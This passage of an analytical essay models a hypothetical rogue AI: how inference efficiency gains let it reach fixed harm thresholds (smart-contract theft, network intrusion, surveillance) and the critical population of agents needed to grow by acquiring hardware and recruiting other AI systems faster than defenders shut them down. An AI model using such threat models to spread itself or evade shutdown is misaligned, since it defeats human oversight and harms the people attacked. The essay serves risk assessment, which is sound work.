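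Zhu's estimate is much lower, because he measures the whole market. He scored 782 models on a common scale and estimated how the price per token changed at a fixed level of capability. It fell by about 40% a year, a 1.7-fold annual gain, with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when groups of new models arrived. Between January and July 2026, the price didn't fall. Gains that arrive with new models would also reach a rogue AI in jumps, and its capacity would hardly change during the long periods in between.

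Zhu found no clear change in the price of a completed task. His token counts came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months. Epoch AI's 13-fold annual decline is also for completed tasks, but it tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu has data on only 14 of the 87 models on that frontier and says his results can't test the 13-fold figure. A rogue AI that could choose any model would also look for the cheapest option, so the market average probably understates its gains. The 13-fold figure probably overstates the gains on fixed chips, because it also reflects changes in hardware and profit margins.

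Price trends that don't hold ability constant are even weaker evidence about f. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Flagship prices showed no clear decline. Models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't, and this premium hid any fall in the underlying price.

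### Estimates based on training

Other estimates cover how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The standard figure, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall a year.

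The two figures cover different periods and different stages of training. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from text. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025, included the training that follows, and fitted its trend to the models that were most efficient for their date. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), places many benchmarks on a single scale so that models tested on different ones can be compared. Its estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

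These figures rest on few observations. In a review of the evidence, Epoch AI warns that relaxing doubtful statistical assumptions could change some of the figures nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data. Updating the software around a trained model doesn't give it the benefit of better data, so a rogue AI would get this part of the gain only by obtaining new parameters or doing its own training.

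Even a correct figure for training would overstate the gain in running models. By the rule of thumb that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model's size, and therefore its compute per token, grows with the square root of its training compute. If the training compute for a given ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold, the compute per token falls about 4-fold to 8-fold, and a threefold fall in training compute becomes a 1.7-fold fall per token. After this rough conversion, the estimates based on training fit reasonably well with the interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for inference. The converted estimates don't show whether the newer model also uses fewer tokens.

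### Many copies of last year's model or few of this year's

The best available ability is getting more expensive to use, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement at the top takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

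The rogue AI with 1,000 chips, which started out finishing 21,600 tasks a day, would therefore have to choose between quantity and quality. After a year at f = 3.2, it could finish about 69,000 tasks of the same difficulty a day. If it switched to the new strongest model and the price per task had risen 3-fold to 18-fold, it would finish between 1,200 and 7,200. This estimate uses the price of a task as a rough measure of the compute it takes. The new model could still be the better choice if last year's model fails at an essential step.

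Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates that over a longer period of seven years, model size grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, these increased compute per task about 17-fold a year. Much of the extra compute went into longer tasks, however. GPT-2 could handle programming tasks that would take a person a few seconds, while the models Ord had in mind could handle tasks that would take a person a few hours.

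How much a rogue AI loses by being limited to the chips it holds depends on the kind of work. Gundlach and colleagues compared frontier progress with progress adjusted for cost. The frontier advanced 48% faster than the cost-adjusted measure on the science questions, but only 14% faster on mathematics and 12% faster on software repair. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, improved programming and mathematics without making the models more expensive to run. The software figure is based on very few models, but if it holds up, a rogue AI with fixed chips could stay fairly close to the frontier in programming, the skill most relevant to cyberattacks.

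Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures the longest task that a model has a better than even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a human would charge, with fractions from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, but the long tasks they do complete are more likely to come in under the cost limit. For a rogue AI with enough chips to run a capable model, the failure rate may therefore be a bigger obstacle to long tasks than the cost.

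### How soon a rogue AI could get better parameters

A rogue AI that couldn't steal a newer model would have to wait for an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On cyber tasks the lag may be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests,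 so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. In September Epoch AI also reported a lag of about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

When closed models are improving quickly, open models can be only a short time behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on cyber tasks in joint British and American government tests, although it outperformed GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported.

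The lag's effect on a rogue AI depends on which kind of model it is. A stolen frontier model begins ahead of everything it could download, and it may be half a year before an open model matches it. Until then, the AI gains mainly from serving software and from whatever improvements it can make itself. An open-weight model can move to the next one as soon as it is published. A constant six-month lag leaves the long-run f unchanged, but at f = 3 it means the AI gets about 1.7 times less work out of each chip than someone with the newest models.

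The new model also has to fit in the memory of the rogue AI's chips. An AI with a very small share of compute can't use a larger open model until someone publishes a compact version. That can happen fairly soon. Epoch AI has found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year, although the frontier has advanced by then.

### A plausible range for f

For fixed chips, the science-question estimate from Gundlach and colleagues has a middle value of about 3 and a range of roughly 1.5 to 7. This assumes the rogue AI can adopt open-weight models as they appear. If it keeps its original parameters, its gains could fall well below that range.

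A rogue AI with a fixed share of the world's compute also benefits from better chips. Multiplying the middle value of 3 by the 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of compute gives 5.4. If the estimate of 3 already includes some of that hardware gain, the true figure is lower, perhaps 3.5, so 4.5 is a reasonable middle value. The low value assumes no gain from hardware, and the high value assumes the full gain. These figures leave out growth in the number of chips. With world capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, a rogue AI that kept its share could, in the middle case, do about 12 times as much work each year as the year before.

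A buyer has no fixed unit of compute, so its f must be the growth in work per dollar. The low value is Zhu's rate for the market, the middle one is close to Gundlach and colleagues' rate for science questions, and the high one is Epoch AI's 13-fold decline. The 50-fold and 200-fold declines don't belong here because they don't account for the growing number of tokens per task. The price of an ability that has just appeared could still fall faster than the high value for a while.

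The uncertainty in f greatly affects timing. Suppose a rogue AI on fixed chips can do a tenth of the work needed for a harm with an absolute threshold, and its model can already perform every step. It would reach the threshold after 5.7 years at f = 1.5, 2.1 years at f = 3, and 1.2 years at f = 7.

| Slice | What f counts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chips | Work from the same chips | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
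| Fixed share | Work per H100-equivalent, before growth in the number of chips | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Fixed budget | Work per dollar | 1.7 | 5 | 13 |

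## Harms that take a fixed amount of work

Some targets don't get harder to attack when defenders have more resources. An old program that nobody maintains has the same flaws whether the world has one million AI chips or fifty million. Efficiency gains can eventually bring such a target within a rogue AI's reach, even if the AI's share of the world's compute keeps shrinking.

### The 56-bit cipher

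Breaking the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a historical example. The US government adopted DES in 1977 to protect unclassified communications, and companies in many countries built it into their products. DES scrambles a message with a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and anyone who can try them all can read the message. The number of keys stayed the same as computers got faster every year.

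In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, used a custom-built machine to find the key to a DES-encrypted test message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. EFF built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000 by connecting an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. It did so to disprove US officials' claim that decrypting one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months.

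The search was somewhat lucky, because the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. At 88 billion keys a second, a full search would have taken nine and a half days, and an average search a little under five. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another 56-bit key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

The search for the DES key would have taken just as long if the person who encrypted the message had owned every other computer in the world. But a defender can sometimes escape this kind of attack with little extra work, in this case by using a longer key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the user's. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's work by 2^72, or almost 5 sextillion, and an attacker whose efficiency grew tenfold every year would need another 22 years to catch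 up.

A longer key protects only the people who switch to it, and only the messages they send afterwards. At the end of 1997, DES was in 747 encryption products, between a third and a half of the market. Any DES message that an eavesdropper had already recorded would stay at 56 bits for good. The threshold was therefore absolute for old messages and for products that nobody updated, but not for users who moved to a better cipher. (How quickly defenders replace weak systems is a separate question.)

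EFF knew exactly how much work the job would take before it started, an advantage that people who worry about rogue AI don't have.

### Bostrom's argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general reason to think some very large harms could have low, fixed thresholds. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

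His main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the easy method had worked, governments would still have had far more money and scientists than any attacker, but that wouldn't have increased the work needed to build a bomb. They could have banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass, metal and batteries, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the method, and some people would have hidden their materials.

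Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

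In Bostrom's scenario, a discovery reduces the work needed to cause a harm until a small group can do it. Cheaper inference instead increases the amount of work a small actor can do. Both matter because they narrow the gap between the work a harm requires and the work a small actor can do.

Even Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons don't have a purely absolute threshold. He thinks that the world could stabilise itself with far more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that protective technology can also close a vulnerability once it becomes affordable. So defenders' resources would matter, but only if they went into stopping nearly every attempt. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His argument makes it plausible that harms with low thresholds exist, but it doesn't identify one that a rogue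 AI could carry out today.

### How long it takes to reach a fixed threshold

Suppose a rogue AI can do only 1/G of the work a harm requires in the time available, and the work it can do grows by a factor of f each year. It reaches the threshold after

t = ln G / ln f

years. This formula and the ones below are illustrations and don't come from the literature. They also assume that the model can already perform every step.

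| Shortfall (G) | f = 3 | f = 10 | f = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |

For a rogue AI on fixed chips, f is plausibly around 3, with a range of about 1.5 to 7. At that rate, a hundredfold shortfall would take 4.2 years to close, with a range of 2.4 to 11.4 years. The 50-fold column matches estimates based on token prices, but that rate is probably far too fast for fixed chips.

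Because the time depends on the logarithm of G, a bad guess about the size of the job doesn't change the answer much. If the job is ten times as big as expected, the wait grows by about two years at f = 3. A mistake about f matters more because it scales the whole wait up or down.

The formula applies to jobs with a deadline. Some jobs, such as decrypting a recorded message, have no deadline, and the AI can start at once and keep its partial results. At f = 3, a job that would take 100 years at today's rate would take about 4.3 years, because the AI would do nearly all of the work near the end.

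Now suppose the defenders' efficiency grows by the same factor, and the work needed for the harm rises in response. With the threshold elasticity ε from the first section, where 0 is purely absolute and 1 is purely relative, the time becomes

t = ln G / ((1 − ε) ln f)

With G = 100 and f = 10, the rogue AI has to wait two years at ε = 0, four years at ε = 0.5, and forever at ε = 1.

That still assumes that both sides' hardware grows at the same rate. If the rogue AI's chips are fixed while the number in the world grows by a factor of g each year, and the defenders' hardware grows in line with it, then

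t = ln G / (ln f − ε ln(f × g))

If the world's stock triples every year, the defenders in the same example grow 30-fold a year, and at ε = 0.5 the wait is about 7.65 years instead of four.

At the more realistic f of 3, however, the defenders' resources would grow ninefold a year. At ε = 0.5, the work needed would then triple each year, as fast as the rogue AI's capacity, so the gap would never close. At ε = 0.2, it would close in seven years. So for an AI that can't get new chips, even a partly relative threshold can stay out of reach forever. The case for absolute thresholds is strong only for targets where defenders hardly respond.

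### Theft from smart contracts

Smart contracts come close to being such targets. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. Its code is usually public, so anyone can look for mistakes, and the amount of money someone could steal is a direct measure of the harm.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The tests ran in simulators, where an AI agent had an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write a program that profited from it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after its training data ended.

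Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits from the same compute as six months earlier. A caption in the article gives the fall from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 as 65.8%, which would make the factor 2.9. At the same pace, the factor over a full year would be roughly 8 to 11. This is above the plausible range of f for fixed chips, perhaps because the ability was new or because the newer models used more compute per token.

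The 70.2% figure also covers only successful attempts on contracts with known flaws, whereas an attacker would use most of its compute on contracts where it finds nothing. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476 in total, an average of $1.22 each, so each flaw cost an average of $1,738 to find and brought an average profit of $109.

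With margins this thin, more efficient inference could raise profits a lot. If all the runs, including the failures, became 3.4 times cheaper, the cost per flaw would fall to about $520 and the profit would rise from $109 to over $1,300, though finding the flaws would take the same amount of work. The code was unlikely to be made any safer, because the developers of one contract didn't answer the researchers and there was no way to contact the developers of the other.

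However, compute soon stops being the limit. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker could steal depended mainly on how much money a contract held. On the most recent problems, two flaws accounted for 92% of the total. To search for new flaws, they screened 9.4 million contracts for criteria such as recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds, which left only 2,849. A rogue AI with a thousand times as many copies could check these contracts faster, but it couldn't steal more than they contained.

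A rogue AI would also have to reach the funds before anyone else did. An independent hacker recovered the funds at risk from one of the flaws, and began returning them to their owners, before the researchers could arrange a rescue. A real attacker took about $1,000 through the other flaw four days after the AI agent found it. The amount of work was fixed in both cases, but the time available depended on how quickly others acted.

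Models have since improved at this. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of SCONE-bench.

### Long attacks on undefended networks

An attack on a company's network takes many more steps. AISI tests AI agents on such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

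AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

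More tokens helped on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million. AISI measured the relationship more precisely on its shorter cyber tasks and found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt, so each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points.

This makes a hard threshold much further away than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of tokens adds five percentage points to the success rate. Going from 20% to 70% would then take ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens. A rogue AI that is 50 points short would therefore have a G of about 1,000 and would have to wait 6.3 years at f = 3 or three years at f = 10. At f = 3, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, so the success rate would rise by a steady five points in that time even though tokens grow exponentially.

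A better model can achieve more without a larger token budget. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the older one with the same budget, although with only ten attempts each, some of the difference could be chance. Most of AISI's shorter tasks don't need a huge budget. AISI found that only around 8% of them went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

An attacker can also use extra tokens to make more attempts instead of longer ones. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Returns are logarithmic for a single attempt on a single hard target, but if the attacker doesn't care which of many separate networks it gets into, ten times as many tokens would produce about ten times as many successes until it ran out of networks.

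Compute is hardly an obstacle at this scale. The rogue AI with 1,000 chips could make 216 attempts a day at 100 million tokens each, even if it had to write every token. Much of an agent's total is text it rereads at each step, which takes less compute than writing. AISI estimates that an attempt this size costs, at list prices, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the cheapest model isn't necessarily the best value.

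All these results come from ranges with no active defenders and none of the defensive software that real companies often use. An agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts, and it starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to get first. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

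Nothing in a range responds to the attacker, so its threshold is absolute. The results can show how G falls as models improve and use more tokens, but not what ε would be against a real company. The calculation for repeated attempts is especially fragile, since nine noisy failures might give defenders enough warning to stop the attack. AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which should better show how much work defenders add for an attacker.

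### Campaigns that need only a few chips

Some harms take so little compute that a rogue AI with a tiny share of it would already be past the threshold. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri, a researcher at RAND, took the size of each campaign from a real case, broke it down into texts, images and audio clips, and measured how much computation an Nvidia V100 needed to generate each kind. He repeated the calculation with many assumptions about details such as model size and post length.

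Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimate of any campaign. At the time, ten of these old chips cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Further efficiency gains would hardly matter, because G is already below 1. Puri also found that the model size needed for a given average score on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in one year, so fewer than ten chips may soon be enough.

For his estimate, he assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which he acknowledges nobody has fully proven. One experiment he cites offers some support, since models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

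A bigger problem is that a past campaign may be a poor guide to how much content is needed now. Puri's disinformation example is 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about Brexit, which some people think influenced the result. Platforms may now remove such posts faster, and readers may have become more suspicious. Many other senders are also competing for the same attention with the same cheap tools. The amount of work needed to change a vote may therefore not be fixed, even though the amount needed to produce the posts is.

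Puri considers the objection that limits on compute would at least keep harmful campaigns small. He replies that scale doesn't always determine impact, though he agrees that it does for threats such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. In surveillance, inference could be the scarce input. Suppose a rogue AI wanted to read everything that 50 million people write, at 10,000 tokens per person per day. It would need to process 500 billion tokens a day, about 23 times as many as its 1,000 chips can produce. At f = 3 it would close the gap in just under three years, and the amount of text to read wouldn't grow if others had more compute. Reading text takes less compute than producing it, so the real gap would probably be smaller. The AI would still need access to the messages, which better inference might not help it get.

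### When compute isn't what runs short

People who discuss small attackers mention biological weapons more often than any other danger. Puri argues that a large advantage in compute may not protect the public from them, since designing a pathogen with AI could be much easier than producing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population. But he points out that someone with a design still needs a laboratory. If the design takes little compute and the laboratory work takes none, it makes no difference whether a rogue AI runs a thousand copies or a million.

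The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial with real laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Half the participants could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet.

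Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and those who succeeded tended to do so sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

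People who used more tokens per session weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, either. The heaviest user used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which the 1,000 chips in the earlier example could produce in under six seconds. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models also often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A hundred times as many tokens from the same models probably wouldn't have solved either problem.

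The trial has serious limits as evidence about a rogue AI. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People who were struggling may have used the most tokens, which could hide a real benefit. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. An AI that directed people step by step might also be more useful than one that waited for beginners to ask the right questions. But a real project would be harder without the fully equipped laboratory and materials that the participants were given.

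A better model could change these results by giving better advice. Running more copies of the same model would help much less, because it would not shorten the laboratory work. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of AI work followed by eight weeks in the laboratory. If inference becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 16 weeks to just under nine, and no further gain in efficiency can bring it below eight. The crossing-time formula applies only to the part of the job that compute can do.

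### Which harms get closer as inference gets cheaper

For each of these harms, something else can run short before inference does:

| Harm | What is likely to run short | Effect of cheaper inference |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from smart contracts | Inference at first, then contracts with much money in them | Large, until the money runs out |
| Breaking into any of many undefended networks | Inference, if the model is capable enough | Roughly proportional |
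| Breaking into one difficult undefended network | The model's ability, then tokens per attempt | Slow, because returns are logarithmic |
| Fraud and disinformation on the scale of past campaigns | People's attention and trust | Small, since a few chips are already enough |
| Mass surveillance | Inference and access to messages | Large, if the AI has access |
| Making a biological weapon | Laboratory skill, materials and time | Small, unless better models also give better advice |

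The argument from absolute thresholds works best for digital harms with many targets and little response from defenders. In these cases, a rogue AI can use every extra copy of itself, and growth in everyone else's compute doesn't increase the work needed to cause the harm. The argument works less well when the AI can't yet do a crucial step.

A rogue AI could use spare inference to earn or steal enough money to buy things that inference can't produce directly, such as accounts, data, materials or human labor. It would then depend on other people to sell them, and a laboratory supplier can turn down a suspicious customer no matter how many copies of itself the AI is running.

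## The number of agents needed for self-sustaining growth

A rogue AI could also use its copies to obtain more hardware or recruit more AI systems, so its share of compute wouldn't stay fixed. If a larger group is better at expanding than a smaller one, there may be a *critical population*, a number of agents above which the group gains members faster than it loses them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of when such a number exists. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and don't expect it to make precise predictions about real systems.

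A population is measured in units, where a unit is an active AI system that can help add more units. Copying a model's parameters onto a server therefore does not add a unit until the new copy is running and taking part. A new unit can be a fresh copy or an already running AI system that joins the group. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system, so 5,000 copies could amount to far fewer than 5,000 units.

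### Growth without cooperation

In the simplest version, every unit works alone and makes one attempt per period to add to the population. Four quantities determine what happens:

- N is the number of units.
- q is the chance that one unit's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of its units that the population loses per period, for example because defenders shut them down or their money runs out.

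The population gains κqN units per period and loses μN, so on average it changes by

N × (κq − μ)

The agent population grows if q, each agent's chance of success per period, is above μ/κ, and shrinks if q is below it. Here μ is the fraction of agents lost per period and κ is the average number of agents each success adds. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, the population grows only if q is above 20%. If q is 10%, the population shrinks by 5% per period, whether it starts with ten agents or ten thousand.

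Cheaper inference wouldn't stop such a population from shrinking if it only increased the number of copies. Gains and losses would both grow in proportion to that number, so the population would keep shrinking at the same percentage rate.

### Growth with cooperation

Some animals do better in larger groups, which ecologists call the Allee effect. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. When the effect is strong, a population below a critical size dies out and one above it grows.

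Crawley and Tanaka get the same result for AI agents by letting all N units work on one joint attempt per period. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN units, as it might if one discovery gave every member of the group a way to add more. The average change per period is now

N × (κp(N) − μ)

The group grows when p(N) exceeds p_crit = μ/κ. This is the same ratio as before, but a larger group can now exceed it even if its individual agents are no more capable.

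To work out how p rises with N, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They also assume that going deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, at a rate ρ (rho) per level. If the group's useful work is proportional to its size, this gives

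p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, and p_ref is that group's chance of success. The exponent β, equal to ρ / ln B, is the *collaboration gain*. Doubling the population multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β), so a higher β means that extra agents help more. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

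In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, while growth requires 20%. With β = 0.035, the bracket is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power of 1/0.035 gives about 29, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463. The laboratory would see that 16 agents cannot sustain themselves and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 of the same agents could not either.

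Raising the success chance from 10% to 20% takes 29 times as many agents because each doubling reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%. For the same reason, a population just above the threshold barely grows. With the earlier values of κ and μ, 1,000 units would grow by about 1% per period and 10,000 units by about 4%.

### How cheaper inference affects the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka don't consider cheaper inference. The calculations below apply their formula to it and don't come from the paper.

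Suppose a rogue AI runs 100 units on a fixed set of chips. Inference then becomes more efficient for everyone, and κ and μ rise by the same factor because the rogue AI finds more to take and the defenders find more to shut down. Their ratio, p_crit, stays at 0.20 and the critical population stays at 463, but the rogue AI can run more and more units on the same chips. It crosses the critical population after a 4.6-fold gain in efficiency, even if the defenders have gained just as much. This would take about 1.4 years at f = 3, or between 0.8 and 3.8 years over the plausible range of f.

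The result changes a lot if gains and losses grow at different rates. The table also shows the hardware each critical population would need if every unit is a single copy and each H100 runs five copies, as in the 1,000-chip example.

| Losses compared with gains | p_crit | Critical population | H100s needed | Time for 100 units to cross at f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses lag | 0.15 | 82 | 16 | Already across |
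| Both rise equally | 0.20 | 463 | 93 | 1.4 years |
| Losses pull ahead | 0.30 | about 21,000 | 4,200 | 4.9 years |

Even the largest of these populations would need less than 0.03% of the world's chips in January 2026. If the real numbers were similar to these, limiting rogue AIs to a small share of compute would offer little protection.

Defenders could still stay ahead by slightly increasing the rate of shutdowns. When β is this low, extra copies help the rogue AI only slightly, while small changes in the loss rate change the threshold a lot. To cancel out a tripling of the rogue AI's copies, defenders would only have to raise p_crit from 0.20 to 0.23, for example by shutting down 11.5% of the units per period instead of 10%. The threshold elasticity ε is 0 if the defenders' extra work leaves the ratio of losses to gains unchanged. If losses rise in proportion to that work and gains stay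 the same, ε is about 7 near the values in the example, compared with 1 for a purely relative threshold. So the critical population is an absolute threshold only if the defenders' extra compute doesn't lead to more shutdowns.

A better model can also help the rogue AI more than extra copies would. If a new model raised the success chance of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical population would fall from 463 to about 90, which the 100 units would already exceed.

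### Where the model could fail

The equations describe an average, which can be misleading when growth depends on rare successes. Suppose a group is exactly at the threshold, with a 20% chance of success, κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. A success makes the group 40% larger after losses, and a failure makes it 10% smaller. Two successes and eight failures, the expected result over ten periods, would leave it at 84% of its original size. The average over many such groups stays level only because a few lucky ones grow a lot. A typical group would need a success chance of about 24% to grow, which requires 1,900 units instead of 463. The difference is smaller if each success adds fewer units and losses per period are lower.

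The model also assumes an unlimited supply of computers, credentials and recruitable AI systems. Crawley and Tanaka say that κ should fall as the population grows if these become scarce. In the example, a population of 1,000 would stop growing if κ dropped by just a tenth, so a group could cross the threshold, use up the easiest targets and stall at a modest size.

Larger groups are probably also easier to notice. The model assumes that each unit faces the same risk of loss regardless of group size, which might be true of expiring credentials but is doubtful for detection. A group ten times the critical size has a success chance of 26%, so it would shrink if its losses rose from 10% to more than about 13% of its members per period. Defenders who find one member may also find evidence that leads them to the others, so a large part of the group could be lost at once.

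Then there is the assumption that the work divides cleanly. In the paper's appendix, Crawley and Tanaka try out several alternatives on the same example:

| How useful work grows with the population | Result |
|---|---|
| In proportion | Growth above 463 units |
| More slowly, as N^0.72 | Growth above about 1,714 |
| Levels off at a scale of about 1,500 units | Growth above about 550, but none at any size if β is below 0.026 |
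| Peaks at 1,500 units and then falls | Growth only between about 761 and 2,610 |

The 1,714 figure applies only if β describes returns to useful work. A β measured by comparing groups of different sizes already includes the effect of duplicated work, so also using the lower exponent would count that effect twice. The case with a peak also requires that the group can't avoid congestion. Agents that could sit idle or split into independent teams would fall under the levelling-off case.

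### Evidence on returns to more agents

Little public data exists on how well groups of agents of different sizes do at cyber tasks. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328.

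If everything else stays as in the example, the SEC-Bench Pro range would put the critical population between about 88 and 1,800, and the BrowseComp range would put it between 23 and 45. But each fit rests on three data points, OpenAI gave no trial counts or standard errors, and neither test involves adding members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only as a consistency check and warn against extrapolating them to larger groups. A critical population of 463 is 29 times the largest group in the data.

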